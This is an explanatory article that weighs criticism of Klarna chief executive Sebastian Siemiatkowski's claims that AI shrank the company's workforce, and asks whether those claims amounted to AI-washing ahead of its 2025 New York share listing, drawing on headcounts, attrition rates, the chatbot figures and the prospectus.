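# Criticism of Sebastian Siemiatkowski's AI claims as AI-washing before Klarna's 2025 share listing

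## What Siemiatkowski claimed and what critics mean by AI-washing

Klarna is a Swedish payments company whose main business is "buy now, pay later" lending. It pays the shop at once and collects from the shopper in instalments, often without interest when the term is short, according to SiliconANGLE's *Klarna rises 14.6% in NYSE debut as ‘buy now, pay later’ giant* (2025). Sebastian Siemiatkowski, its chief executive, founded the company in Stockholm in 2005 with Niklas Adalberth and Victor Jacobsson. The trade publication Banking Dive counts it among the first firms of its kind. Klarna earns most of its revenue from fees that merchants pay. It is also a bank, with a licence held by its Swedish subsidiary.

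From December 2023, Siemiatkowski repeatedly said in public that generative AI was letting Klarna do the same work, or more, with fewer people. Critics link these claims to the company's September 2025 share listing in New York and accuse him of AI-washing, which means overstating the role of AI in a business, either to investors or as the reason for job cuts. Much of the argument depends on his exact wording. His claims varied considerably in strength over those two years, and some of the coverage left out the qualifications he attached to most of them.

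### The claims, December 2023 to June 2025

Siemiatkowski's first claim was about hiring. He told the Telegraph, a British newspaper, that Klarna was hiring only engineers because tools like ChatGPT meant it needed "fewer people to do the same thing", according to TNW's *Klarna freezes hiring, citing AI ‘productivity gains’* (4 December 2023). He planned no layoffs but expected the company to shrink through natural attrition, meaning that Klarna would not replace people who chose to leave. He mentioned attrition in nearly everything he said about staff numbers afterwards.

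At this stage the claim was fairly tentative, and Klarna based its hiring freeze partly on what AI had already done at the company and partly on what it expected AI to do. In Vice's *Buy now pay later giant to shrink human workforce as it goes*, a spokesperson described a "wait-and-see approach" in which Klarna would look for more savings from AI before deciding how many people it needed. The company saw no point in hiring as though the technology did not exist. The spokesperson said that more than half the staff were using the business version of ChatGPT, and that AI was helping to settle disputes between buyers and sellers, which saved 60,000 hours of customer service time a year. Engineers were exempt from the freeze because Klarna did not trust AI to develop products by itself.

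The best-known claim came on 27 February 2024, when Klarna (2024) announced the first month's results of a customer service chatbot it had built with OpenAI. Klarna said the chatbot had held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing "the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents". Customers finished their business in under 2 minutes, down from 11, and repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. Satisfaction scores matched those of human agents. Klarna expected the chatbot to add $40 million to its profit in 2024. OpenAI published the same figures on its customer page, *Klarna*.

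The figure of 700 is the number of full-time human agents who would be needed to do the same volume of work as Klarna's AI. It does not count people Klarna dismissed, and the agents in question did not work for Klarna. Soon after the announcement, Siemiatkowski explained in an interview for CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that Klarna bought its customer service from large outside contractors, whose workers "are not employees". He said Klarna had needed about 3,000 of these outsourced agents on average and now needed a little more than 2,000. A spokesperson gave the new number as around 2,300, according to Davies (2024), in *Klarna's AI bot is doing the work of 700 employees*. Klarna's own staff, roughly 4,000 people at the time, were counted separately.

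He also told CBS News that the $40 million was the difference between Klarna's contractor budget for that year and what it now expected to spend. The forecast was based on one month of data.

In the same interview, Siemiatkowski also said that the chatbot would not lead to layoffs among employees in the short term and that customers could still ask for a human. He objected to people linking the chatbot to the layoffs of 2022, when Klarna cut around 800 jobs after investor sentiment turned. He said none of those 800 had worked in customer service and called the two events "totally separate things". Klarna was now shrinking through attrition, having stopped recruiting in October 2023.

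That week, a Klarna spokesperson went further than Siemiatkowski had in qualifying his claims about AI. In *Klarna froze hiring because of AI*, Hogg (2024) noted that Klarna's headcount at the end of 2023 was around 25% below the year's average, and asked the company about it. The spokesperson replied that AI did not directly explain the fall in 2023, though it now played a part in recruitment, and that it let Klarna grow without adding staff as fast as it otherwise would have. Taken literally, this last claim is that AI slowed the growth of Klarna's workforce rather than reducing its size.

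By August 2024 the emphasis had moved to the size of the whole company. On the 27th, as Klarna published its half-year results, Siemiatkowski told the Financial Times that "internally, we speak directionally about 2,000" employees. He declined to set a deadline in the same remark, according to Tech.eu's *Klarna could halve workforce to around 2,000 by leveraging AI* (2024). The workforce had already fallen from 5,000 to 3,800 in twelve months. In its half-year report, Klarna credited investment in AI with lowering operating expenses, and the company said that revenue per employee had risen by 73% in a year, from about 4 million to 7 million Swedish kronor, according to LBC's *Klarna plans to nearly halve workforce as AI replaces human jobs* (2024).

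Klarna was again careful to explain how its workforce had shrunk. LBC reported that none of the reduction had come through redundancies. A spokesman, Joel Hedin, attributed the year's loss of about 24% of staff to "natural attrition" combined with the hiring freeze. Business Insider first published its story without that explanation and added it in a correction on 28 August, after Klarna got in touch (Wee, *Klarna only needs half its staff*). The company also maintained that it had not tried to push people out by holding back promotions or pay rises, and was simply not replacing most employees who left.

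Siemiatkowski made the strongest of these statements on 12 December 2024, when he told Bloomberg Television that, in his opinion, "AI can already do all of the jobs" that humans do, and that what remained was a question of how people applied it. *Klarna’s CEO warns AI is already capable of doing any human job* (Burleigh, 2025) gives the remark in full. In the same interview he said that Klarna had been able to stop hiring a year earlier while AI did the work of hundreds of staff. Headcount had fallen 22% to 3,500 in that time, which he attributed mostly to attrition, according to Fortune's *Klarna stopped all hiring a year ago to replace workers with AI* (2024). He said that people stay at a technology company for about five years, so a fifth of them leave every year, and "by not hiring, we're simply shrinking" (ITPro, *Klarna has stopped hiring amid its relentless AI efficiency drive*).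 Employees had a reason to go along with this because he had promised them part of the savings in their pay.

Siemiatkowski's remark about all jobs caused a stir, and in early January 2025 he explained it in a post on X. He argued that work is reasoning combined with knowledge and experience, and that computers had more or less achieved reasoning, which he considered the hard part. He concluded that AI could do every job, including his own, a prospect he called "gloomy". *Klarna CEO says he feels ‘gloomy’ because AI is developing so quickly* (Lake, 2025) reproduces much of the post. On this reading, the December statement concerns what AI could do in principle and is not evidence of what it was doing at Klarna, where, by his count, about 200 people were using it for their core work.

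On 14 May 2025, Siemiatkowski told the US business channel CNBC that Klarna's workforce had shrunk by about 40%, from about 5,000 employees to almost 3,000. Later coverage repeated this figure most. He named AI and attrition among the causes, and put attrition at 15–20% a year, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna CEO*. Two months earlier, Klarna had listed AI among its reasons for the smaller workforce in its prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Less than a week before the CNBC interview, Siemiatkowski had told Bloomberg that Klarna was recruiting people for customer service again.

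His last notable statement before the listing came in June, on a London Times podcast. This time he said Klarna's headcount had fallen from 5,500 to 3,000 over two years. He had given the starting number as 5,000 in August 2024 and 4,500 in December, depending on where he began the count. He predicted that AI would eliminate enough white-collar jobs to cause a recession, at least in the short term. He said many technology executives play down such effects, and "I don't want to be one of them" (Hogg, 2025, *Klarna CEO predicts AI-driven job displacement will cause a recession*).

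### The listing

Klarna priced its shares at $40 each on 9 September 2025, and they began trading on the New York Stock Exchange the next day. Klarna itself sold only 5 million of the 34.3 million shares offered, according to its announcement (Klarna, 2025), so about $200 million of the proceeds went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. The sale raised $1.37 billion in total and valued Klarna at about $15 billion, according to a Reuters report carried by Business Day, *Klarna CEO admits lender went too fast on AI* (2025). Siemiatkowski, who owned about 7% of the company, sold none of his shares. The shares closed at $45.82 on the first day of trading, up 14.6%.

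On the day Klarna priced its shares, Siemiatkowski also told Reuters that the company had "probably over-indexed a little bit" on using AI to cut costs. Reuters published the remark the next day, as trading opened.

### Two meanings of AI-washing

The term has an older meaning in securities regulation, where it describes a company misleading investors about its use of AI, much as "greenwashing" describes a company exaggerating its care for the environment. An early US case came on 18 March 2024, three weeks after Klarna's chatbot announcement, when the Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2024), announced settled charges against Delphia, an investment adviser in Toronto. Between 2019 and 2023 Delphia had told the public that its AI used clients' data to predict which companies and trends were about to succeed. The SEC found that Delphia did not have that capability. The firm paid a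 penalty of $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings, and a second adviser, Global Predictions, paid $175,000 in a similar case. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, said, "Such AI washing hurts investors." His head of enforcement, Gurbir Grewal, warned publicly traded companies that they too must take care when describing their adoption of AI.

In the newer sense of AI-washing, a company cuts staff for financial reasons, or because it hired too many people during the pandemic, and gives AI as the cause. Rumage (2026), in *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?*, traces the shift to this meaning and quotes the research firm Forrester, which defines the practice as "attributing financially motivated cuts to future AI implementation". Citing AI makes the cuts look like foresight, whereas admitting to weak sales or overhiring reflects badly on management. Peter Cohan, who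 teaches management at Babson College, told Rumage that AI is "the least bad reason companies can use". In a survey of US hiring managers that Rumage cites, nearly 60% said they stress AI when they explain cuts or slower hiring because people react better to it than to financial problems.

The full charge against Klarna combines the two meanings. It holds that AI explains much less of the smaller workforce than Siemiatkowski suggested, and that he told the story to attract potential investors. Both parts appeared in print long before the listing. In December 2023, Vice observed that Klarna was preparing to go public and that "Wall Street cannot get enough of AI". The following August, Hogg (2024) wrote in *Klarna has 1,800 employees it hopes AI will render obsolete* that AI's contribution to Klarna's growth "may be overstated", and that Siemiatkowski would be making every public comment with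 the listing in mind.

Either part of the accusation can be false while the other is true. If AI really did let Klarna run with 2,000 fewer people, telling investors so was ordinary salesmanship, and arguably something they needed to know. If AI explains little of the fall but Siemiatkowski was mostly addressing politicians and the public, he was wrong, perhaps carelessly so, but he was not misleading buyers of shares. He has always described his audience this way. He told CBS News that he published the chatbot figures to make policymakers aware that the change was already happening. But in the press release with those figures, he also promised "better returns for our investors".

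Klarna fits neither definition well, which is part of why people still argue about it. Delphia did not have the AI it advertised, whereas Klarna had a chatbot that was answering customers in 23 markets. Forrester described companies that announce layoffs before they have AI ready to do the work, but Klarna announced no layoffs in these years and instead stopped replacing people who left. The dispute over cause is therefore about the hiring freeze, and it depends on how many people Klarna would have employed by 2025 if ChatGPT had never appeared.

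## Whether AI explains Klarna's smaller workforce

Nobody can observe how Klarna's staff numbers would have changed without AI, but the published headcounts narrow the range of answers. The most reliable ones are in the March 2025 prospectus. Banking Dive reported the prospectus figures for full-time employees at the end of 2022, 2023 and 2024. Klarna reported a later figure, 2,907, in November 2025.

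| Date | Full-time employees | Change | Expected with 20% attrition and no hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 5,527 | | |
| End of 2023 | 4,352 | −21% | 4,422 |
| End of 2024 | 3,422 | −21% | 3,482 |
| Reported in November 2025 | 2,907 | −15% | |

The last column shows the result if about a fifth of the staff leave every year, as Siemiatkowski says, and Klarna replaces none of them. Both results are within about 70 people of the actual number. A hiring freeze alone could therefore produce a fall of this size, whatever the reason for the freeze.

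The 20% attrition figure is rough, and by May 2025 Siemiatkowski was putting it at 15–20%, PYMNTS reported. A rate of 15% would leave roughly 350 of the jobs lost in 2023 and 280 of those lost in 2024 unexplained. The actual rate was probably closer to 20%. *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski's blunt truths about Klarna's AI-first future* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2025) reports that he said in June 2025 that Klarna was shrinking by 10 to 15 people a week through attrition, which is between 17% and 26% a year on a staff of 3,000.

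### Where the count starts

Siemiatkowski has described the same decline from several starting points, which changes the percentage. A fall to 3,000 employees is a drop of a third from 4,500, 40% from 5,000 and 46% from the prospectus figure of 5,527. Each starting point is probably right for some date, such as mid-2023 for 5,000 and late 2023 for 4,500.

The highest starting point is harder to defend. After the listing, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg Television that headcount had fallen from 7,400 to about 3,000, or nearly 60%, according to HRreview's *AI halved Klarna workforce without layoffs, says chief*. Klarna was last that size in the first half of 2022. When it announced layoffs that May, its internal Slack had 7,539 members, according to *Inside the Layoffs at Klarna* (2022) in The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers. Slack membership may include some people who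 were not full-time employees. But if the counts are at all comparable, about 1,900 of the 4,400 jobs lost had gone by the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release. AI cannot have replaced those people, and the 2022 layoffs contradict the headline's "without layoffs" for the period as a whole.

### When the fall happened

Even by the prospectus figures, much of the decline came before Klarna announced the chatbot's first results in February 2024. The company lost 2,105 full-time employees over 2023 and 2024, 1,175 of them (56%) in 2023.

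The timing of the hiring freeze also casts doubt on the AI explanation. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the freeze began only in the autumn of 2023. At 20% attrition a year, three months without hiring would have reduced Klarna's workforce by about 300 people, but it fell by nearly four times as many that year. If attrition explains the whole drop, Klarna must have left most vacancies empty from about January 2023. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, he recalls that at that point he had tried ChatGPT and was still looking for a way to meet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

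Klarna had also frozen hiring once before, for reasons unrelated to AI. It began holding back recruitment in some departments in March 2022 and stopped hiring in early May, when The Pragmatic Engineer spoke to engineers whose applications Klarna had put on hold. It is unclear how far hiring returned to normal between that freeze and the one Klarna credited to AI.

Klarna has given inconsistent explanations for the fall in its workforce in 2023, and the earlier one fits the dates better. In February 2024, its spokesperson told Hogg that AI did not directly explain that year's fall. A year later, Klarna's prospectus attributed the reduction to a "strategic decision to reduce our overall headcount" and to efficiency from "leveraging AI", without making an exception for 2023.

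Klarna's workforce shrank through a hiring freeze, but that does not prove its critics right, because AI could be the reason Klarna was able to keep the freeze going. Most companies that stop replacing people run into trouble after a while, because the work still has to be done. If AI took over enough of that work, it did cause the smaller workforce, in the sense that Klarna would otherwise have had to start hiring again. This is a more modest claim than "AI replaced 2,000 people", and critics cannot refute it with the headcounts.

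### The engineers

One of Siemiatkowski's statements makes attrition a less complete explanation than the table suggests. He said in June 2025 that the number of engineers had stayed at 1,500 and that the whole reduction had come from functions such as marketing, analytics and operations, according to TBPN Digest's interview summary, *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on 20 years building from Burger King* (2025).

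If so, the rest of Klarna's workforce fell from 4,027 people at the end of 2022 to 2,852 at the end of 2023 and 1,922 at the end of 2024, or about 31% a year. Attrition of 20% would account for some 800 departures in 2023 and 570 in 2024, leaving about 730 over the two years that it would not explain. He also said that Klarna had spared the staff who sell to large merchants, so the remaining departments must have shrunk even faster.

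There may be an ordinary explanation. The 1,500 is a round number from an interview, and turnover may be higher in marketing or operations than among engineers. Some people probably also changed jobs within the company. Siemiatkowski says several hundred of Klarna's business staff have learned to work with code, and anyone who moved into engineering would count as a loss in their old department.

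But some of the departures may not have been natural attrition. Siemiatkowski told Edgecliffe-Johnson that Klarna gathers about 200 employees at a time on video calls to ask where technology could remove inefficiencies, and that the process can leave dozens of them without a role. They go "on the bench" until someone resigns. He said 80% find a new position within days, so how natural the attrition is depends partly on what happens to the other 20%. Business Insider has also reported on a "talent pool" at Klarna and on exit packages. Someone who loses a role and then accepts money to leave has not left by choice in the ordinary sense, even if the company never announces a layoff.

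Klarna has drawn this kind of distinction before. In May 2022 it offered separation agreements to some of its European staff. Managers in one department told their teams that this was not a layoff and that the company was inviting people to leave, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. Employees who had not been offered the package asked for it, and Klarna refused.

The bench weakens the claim that the workforce shrank only because people chose to leave, but it supports Klarna's claim that AI helped shrink it. If staff keep finding that software can do a colleague's work, technology is removing jobs directly, and the hiring freeze is not just a budget decision with AI as the excuse.

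### Overhiring during the pandemic

The main rival explanation is that Klarna hired too many people in the boom of 2020 and 2021 and has been correcting the mistake since. Fabian Stephany, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, made this argument to CNBC in October 2025. According to TechSpot, he doubted that real efficiency gains had caused the layoffs companies were blaming on AI, and said the companies were "scapegoating" the technology. He thought managers who had misjudged their needs two or three years earlier would rather cite AI than admit it. In Outsource Accelerator's account of his argument, Klarna and the language-learning company Duolingo had both "significantly overhired".

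There is plenty of evidence that Klarna overhired. It raised more than $1.6 billion between March and June 2021, at a valuation that reached $45.6 billion, and hired heavily in the United States. One employee told The Pragmatic Engineer that Klarna had pushed "to hire more employees than we engineers thought was needed". On 4 May 2022, Klarna announced a new development centre in Lisbon and plans to hire another 500 people. Less than three weeks later, it cut about 10% of its staff, roughly 700 people, and blamed the economy. Its valuation dropped to $6.7 billion that year.

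Edgecliffe-Johnson wrote that Klarna had cut its staff by 39% over two years to reduce losses, which Siemiatkowski blamed partly on his own overhiring. Klarna therefore had good reason to stop recruiting even without ChatGPT.

The choice of departments also fits this account. The number of engineers held steady while the marketing department shrank, and companies that need to save money often protect the people who build the product. The 2022 layoffs seem to have followed a similar pattern, with product teams losing fewer people than administrative ones, according to an engineer who described a department meeting to the newsletter. The difference between departments may therefore not reflect what AI could and could not do in 2023.

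Overhiring can explain why Klarna had too many people for its business in 2022, but it becomes a less convincing explanation in later years. Revenue grew by 22% in 2023 and 24% in 2024, and the value of purchases made through Klarna rose by 14% in 2024. A company that was only overstaffed would grow into its workforce at that pace and then have to recruit, but Klarna's workforce kept shrinking at about the same rate. Some change in how the company worked must have made that possible, and AI is an obvious candidate for at least part of it.

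Stephany was also talking about layoffs, and Klarna had announced none since 2022. That October, Siemiatkowski replied that there had been no layoffs due to AI, and that AI was "only part of that story". This was close to what the spokesperson had said in February 2024, but very different from some of Siemiatkowski's own remarks in between.

### Klarna's evidence for AI

As evidence, Klarna usually compares its growth with its costs. In February 2026 it reported that since the last quarter of 2022 its revenue had grown by 104% while headcount had fallen by 49% and operating expenses by 8%. These figures show that Klarna needs far fewer people for each dollar it takes in, but they do not show why.

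A lender's revenue can grow for reasons that have little to do with the size of its workforce. Klarna's interest income rose by 29% in 2025, which its *Annual Report 2025* attributes to longer loans and better returns on its cash. Advertising revenue rose from $13 million in 2020 to $180 million in 2024, according to the prospectus. Klarna also closed its accounts with more than 1,500 software suppliers in two years, and it has passed much of the saving on wages to the remaining staff. Operating expenses before credit losses still rose by 4% in 2025, mainly because Klarna paid its employees more in shares.

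Hogg had raised a similar objection in August 2024. He wrote that Klarna was benefiting from lower interest rates, and that many technology companies, having cut back after the pandemic, were reporting higher revenue per employee.

Siemiatkowski's accounts of particular tasks are better evidence because they describe what the AI did. One is about disputes in which a customer says a parcel never arrived and the shop says it sent it. Staff had to collect evidence from both sides, and there was always a backlog. He told Sequoia Capital that a team at Klarna built an AI assistant to help staff decide these cases, and that about two months after its first demonstration the team ran out of cases and asked for more. In marketing, one of the departments that shrank, he said a campaign that once took a month or two could now go live in a week with fewer people.

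Both examples come from Siemiatkowski himself, who was speaking to an investor in both Klarna and OpenAI and gave no staff numbers for either example. Figures for AI use across the company are hard to interpret. Klarna's prospectus said that 96% of employees used generative AI in some way by August 2024, but that December Siemiatkowski put the number using it for their core work at about 200. The 96% would include employees who only occasionally use ChatGPT to edit an email.

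AI probably had little to do with the fall in Klarna's workforce in 2023 and more to do with the company's ability to keep shrinking it in 2024 and 2025, though how much more is a guess.

### The 700 agents

Klarna's most famous AI statistic refers to outsourced agents, who are not counted among Klarna's employees. Cutting all of them would not have changed the headcounts in the table above.

The figure also did not mean that the contractors had dismissed 700 people. Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital that those firms employ hundreds of thousands of people and have many other clients, so as far as he knew nobody had yet lost a job because of the chatbot. He expected that to change in the longer term. The figure matches the roughly 700 people Klarna laid off in 2022 only by coincidence, though some press coverage set the two numbers side by side. Those people were Klarna's own employees, and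 the company cut their jobs six months before ChatGPT came out.

The figure is reasonably accurate as a measure of chat volume. The chatbot's 2.3 million conversations in the first month, divided among 700 people working 21 days, is about 156 per person per day. At the old average of 11 minutes each, those chats would take more than 28 hours, so each agent would have to handle three or four at once in an eight-hour shift. Human agents do handle several chats at once, as Siemiatkowski explained in the same interview, so Klarna does not seem to have inflated the number by counting them as if they handled only one at a time.

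The drop from 11 minutes to 2 is therefore also a poor measure of labour saved. A chat with a human takes longer largely because the agent is busy with other customers in between. Some of the improvement also came from better instructions. Klarna had to rewrite its manuals so that the AI could follow them, and Siemiatkowski said this made the human agents better at their jobs too.

The chatbot handled two thirds of the chats, but Klarna estimated that it did the work of 700 of about 3,000 agents, less than a quarter. This is probably because human agents kept the slow cases and any work that did not arrive by chat. Siemiatkowski acknowledged that there were many complex queries the AI did not resolve well. Klarna later raised its estimate to 853 agents, a fairly small increase for a period in which AI models improved greatly.

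### Open jobs during the freeze

In December 2024, just after Siemiatkowski had said that Klarna stopped hiring a year earlier, TechCrunch counted more than 50 open jobs at the company. Klarna replied that it was backfilling, or replacing some of the employees who had left.

The answer is plausible, because a company that loses a fifth of its 1,500 engineers every year has to hire about 300 a year to keep the same number. But "stopped hiring" was still an exaggeration. Because Klarna kept hiring, more people left than the net figures show, so natural attrition has to account for even more departures.

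### What would isolate AI's share

Klarna could answer much of this from its personnel records. It would need to count how many people joined and left each department every month since 2021, with resignations listed separately from agreed exits. It would also need to separate out any staff who left with a business it sold, such as Klarna Checkout in 2024. The count should include outsourced agents, because moving work to contractors could otherwise look like a saving from AI.

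That would show how the workforce shrank, but not what would have happened without AI. Comparing teams offers the best chance of finding that out. Klarna did not force anyone to use AI at first, and Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital that some teams adopted it eagerly while others were less curious. If AI made the hiring freeze manageable, the early adopters should have kept up with their work as people left, while the other teams should have fallen behind or asked to recruit. The early adopters may have been better run to begin with, so the comparison would also need each team's record from before 2023. Other payment companies that froze hiring in 2022 and used AI less would offer a second check, particularly if they had to resume recruiting sooner than Klarna did.

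## Whether the claims were aimed at investors

Klarna's shares were worth more if investors believed that AI was shrinking the workforce than if they believed the company was correcting its overhiring. The wage bill would fall either way, but a company can correct overhiring only once, while AI might let Klarna keep growing for years without adding staff. Siemiatkowski therefore had a financial reason to prefer the AI explanation, whether or not he believed it.

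### What the AI story could do for the share price

Siemiatkowski's AI claims could raise Klarna's share price by increasing both the profit investors expected and the amount they would pay for each dollar of it.

Klarna forecast that the chatbot would add $40 million to profit in 2024. An investor who expected the same gain every year and was willing to pay 20 times annual profit would value the chatbot at $800 million, or about 5% of the $15 billion at which Klarna eventually listed. Savings across the whole workforce could be worth several times that.

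Investors usually pay more per dollar of profit for a company they see as a software business than for one they see as a lender, because a software company can add customers at little extra cost, while a lender needs more capital as it grows and loses money when borrowers fail to repay. Klarna has features of both. Alex Johnson, who analysed the prospectus in his newsletter Fintech Takes, found that interest made up 24% of Klarna's 2024 revenue and merchant fees more than half. Heavy use of AI and a small staff made Klarna look more like a technology company.

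Klarna also had a lot of lost value to recover. Its valuation fell from $45.6 billion in 2021 to $6.7 billion in 2022, and Fortune reported that analysts valued it at about $14.6 billion by December 2024. AI was at most one reason for the recovery, since revenue grew by about half over 2023 and 2024 and interest rates fell in 2024.

### The claims and the filing timetable

| Date | Progress towards the listing | Statements about AI |
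|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Press reports of a planned listing | The chatbot does the work of 700 agents |
| August 2024 | No public comment from Siemiatkowski | The workforce could fall to about 2,000 |
| November–December 2024 | Confidential filing in November | AI can already do all human jobs |
| March–April 2025 | Public filing in March, pause in April | The prospectus links the smaller workforce to AI |
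| May–June 2025 | Waiting for better market conditions | The workforce is 40% smaller; AI may cause a recession |
| September 2025 | Shares begin trading | Klarna probably went too far in using AI to cut costs |
| October 2025 | Already listed | Other executives play down AI's effect on jobs |
| February 2026 | Already listed | Klarna will have fewer than 2,000 staff by 2030 |

Klarna said on 13 November 2024 that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its registration documents, "ending months of speculation" (Daly, 2024, *Klarna readies U.S. IPO with valuation recovering from plunge*). It filed publicly on 14 March 2025 but put the listing on hold three weeks later, after new US tariffs unsettled the markets. Shares in Affirm, a US rival, had halved between mid-February and early April, according to Edgecliffe-Johnson.

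Siemiatkowski made his strongest claim, that AI could already do every job, a month after the confidential filing. The timing looks suspicious, although he had been making similar claims for a year by then. Klarna was also more or less ready to list throughout this period. Siemiatkowski told Edgecliffe-Johnson that he and his chairman had wanted the company to be well known and profitable in the United States before it listed, and that it had met both conditions in 2023. Almost anything he said about AI before September 2025 came in the run-up to a listing, so the timing is weak evidence of his reasons.

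### What Klarna told investors in the prospectus

The claims in Klarna's prospectus were aimed at investors, since a prospectus exists to inform people who might buy shares. Johnson wrote that Klarna had built "a big part of its pitch" to investors around cutting the cost of operations and software, and that it mainly credited AI. Between 2022 and 2024, Klarna's operating expenses fell by 47 percentage points as a share of revenue.

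Klarna's wording on staff is more cautious than Siemiatkowski's interviews. Klarna attributed the fall in headcount to its own decision to cut staff and its use of AI, and wrote that it expected the number of employees to keep falling, Banking Dive reported. It did not say in this passage how many jobs AI had replaced or how far the workforce would shrink. The wording is consistent with AI explaining either a small or a large share of the fall.

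Siemiatkowski's interviews were more careful than the passage in the prospectus in one respect. He nearly always mentioned natural attrition, whereas the passage presents the reduction in staff as Klarna's decision.

Companies have a legal reason to be careful in a prospectus. Under the US Securities Act, buyers can sue over an untrue statement in the registration documents without proving intent to deceive. For a remark on television, they would generally have to show intent or recklessness. Klarna also warned that its lending decisions were fully automated and that errors in the underlying models could lead it to misprice loans or approve the wrong ones. That warning concerns credit risk, not whether AI would keep reducing staff costs.

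Klarna's revenue and staff figures imply that revenue per employee rose from about $340,000 in 2022 to $820,000 in 2024. If the workforce had stayed the same size, revenue growth would have raised the figure by half. The rest came from having fewer employees, whatever the reason.

Johnson tested the AI explanation against the cost of customer service and operations, which fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. The drop was $47 million in the year before the chatbot's launch and $37 million in the year of the launch, which led him to suggest that generative AI had contributed "less than we think". The two falls are almost equal as percentages, at 16% and 15%. Klarna could evidently cut these costs without the chatbot, but the chatbot may still have saved money. The easiest savings usually come first, and Klarna may have needed AI to keep cutting costs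 at the same pace while it handled more purchases.

He also pointed out that Klarna's 2024 net profit of $21 million included a $171 million gain from selling Klarna Checkout. Without the sale, Klarna would have lost roughly $150 million. A week before the listing, the investment research firm New Constructs (2025) noted that expenses had risen again, to 109% of revenue in the first half of 2025. It called the profits implied by the expected valuation "highly improbable". Investors who read the accounts had grounds to doubt that AI had made Klarna reliably profitable.

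### Who questioned his motives

Most of those who questioned Siemiatkowski's motives based their arguments on his position and the timing. In August 2024, Hogg linked every public comment to the coming listing. Around the same time, FXC Intelligence's *Are Klarna’s AI-led job cuts a model for the payments industry?* said that Klarna's recent publicity about AI was likely meant to signal its long-term prospects to potential investors. That December, TechCrunch counted Klarna's open jobs and suggested that Siemiatkowski could be trying to convince investors.

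Others wrote more about the effect of the AI story than the intention behind it. The Financial Times predicted in 2024 that AI would be "a key selling point" for a listing, as quoted in Serrano's *This Is Klarna’s Sebastian Siemiatkowski*. City AM's *Klarna’s AI push takes centre stage ahead of IPO* called the AI narrative "undeniably a boon". Chris Jones, managing director of the consultancy PSE, told the paper that an AI push before a listing was "probably a big benefit". A true story can benefit a company as much as a false one, so these comments don't imply that Siemiatkowski was insincere.

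The closest thing to inside testimony comes from Noam Scheiber's early 2025 New York Times article about Siemiatkowski's promotion of AI. According to EnterpriseAM's *Fintech CEO breaks Silicon Valley’s silence on AI in the workforce*, a former Klarna manager told the newspaper that the statements were part of a plan to attract investors, amid concern that Klarna had lost its appeal to investors and the media. The manager had left in 2022, however, and ChatGPT only came out at the end of November that year. The manager may well have known how worried Klarna was about its image, but it is harder to see how they could know why Siemiatkowski said what he did about AI from late 2023 on.

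Internal messages or early drafts of investor presentations would be much better evidence, especially if they showed executives choosing the AI explanation over one they thought more accurate, but nobody appears to have published any.

Siemiatkowski had other reasons to promote AI. A Bloomberg article, carried by Advisor Perspectives as *AI Jobs Shock Is Coming and Firms Aren’t Ready, Klarna CEO Says* (2025), attributed his enthusiasm partly to Klarna's need to cut costs after the boom in financial technology ended. He also needed his staff to use the tools. He himself said he spoke out because other chief executives reassure the public about jobs and then admit in private that the jobs are gone, which he told Edgecliffe-Johnson was "dishonest". Talking like this also carried a commercial risk. After Duolingo's "AI-first" plans caused a backlash, its chief executive had to reassure users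 that the company would still hire people.

### His conduct at the listing and afterwards

Siemiatkowski sold none of his shares in the offering. If he had known that the AI story was hollow, he would have had good reason to sell some before other investors found out. But he still had an interest in a high price, because his stake of about 7% was worth roughly $1 billion at the listing price and gained about $70 million with every further $1 billion on Klarna's valuation. A high price also benefited the existing shareholders who did sell, and who supplied most of the shares on offer.

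He also played down one of Klarna's AI savings in his interview with Reuters on pricing day. Klarna had saved about $2 million by replacing Salesforce's software with tools it built using AI, but he said his investors would not be cheering about that and were "going to look for growth", according to Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots*. This is weak evidence that his pitch did not depend on AI savings, because $2 million is tiny beside the savings he claimed on staff and the interview appeared only after Klarna had set the price. Niclas Neglén, the chief financial officer, told Reuters that AI was "definitely not just a cost play" and would improve Klarna's services over time. AI was still part of the case to investors, now as a source of growth as well as savings.

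Siemiatkowski kept making the claims after the listing, which is the best evidence that they were more than a device for it. In October 2025 he complained that his "tech bros" were "slightly not to the point" about the coming changes to office work, Fortune (2025) reported. In February 2026 he predicted that Klarna would shrink from about 3,000 employees to fewer than 2,000 by 2030, without layoffs (Munis, 2026, *Klarna’s CEO agrees with Dario Amodei*). He said he had seen AI accelerate and knew that Klarna could deliver its plans with the staff it had.

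That forecast is cautious, which makes it weak evidence that he was exaggerating to impress investors. With the 20% annual attrition he cited and no hiring, Klarna would fall below 2,000 employees in about two years. Taking until 2030 implies a decline of about 10% a year, so Klarna would be replacing roughly half of the people who leave. He had also been talking about 2,000 employees since August 2024.

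Still, a listed company also has to attract investors, and by then Klarna's share price had fallen about 59% since the listing, taking its value close to its 2022 low. Siemiatkowski made the forecast on a podcast hosted by a venture capitalist. In its results that month, Klarna reported revenue per employee of $1.24 million and presented it as proof that the right technology and talent let a company "do more with less".

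If Siemiatkowski hoped that AI would get Klarna valued as a technology company, it has not worked for long. Since the listing, the share price has responded mostly to the concerns investors have about a lender. It first closed below $40 on 26 September 2025 amid worries about competition and interest rates, according to Bloomberg Law's *Klarna Sinks Below IPO Price as Fintech Competition Heats Up* (2025). It fell again that November, when Klarna set aside more money for bad loans than analysts had expected. In August 2026 it fell sharply after a weaker forecast, according to Pizzolato's *Klarna announces exec departures, lowers outlook* (2026). In Klarna's results for the second quarter of 2026, Siemiatkowski said that the company measures its progress in "transaction margin dollars", the revenue left after costs that include credit losses.

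### Legal action

No regulator appears to have accused Klarna of misstating its use of AI. Sweden's financial regulator fined it about $45 million in December 2024, but that was over its controls against money laundering.

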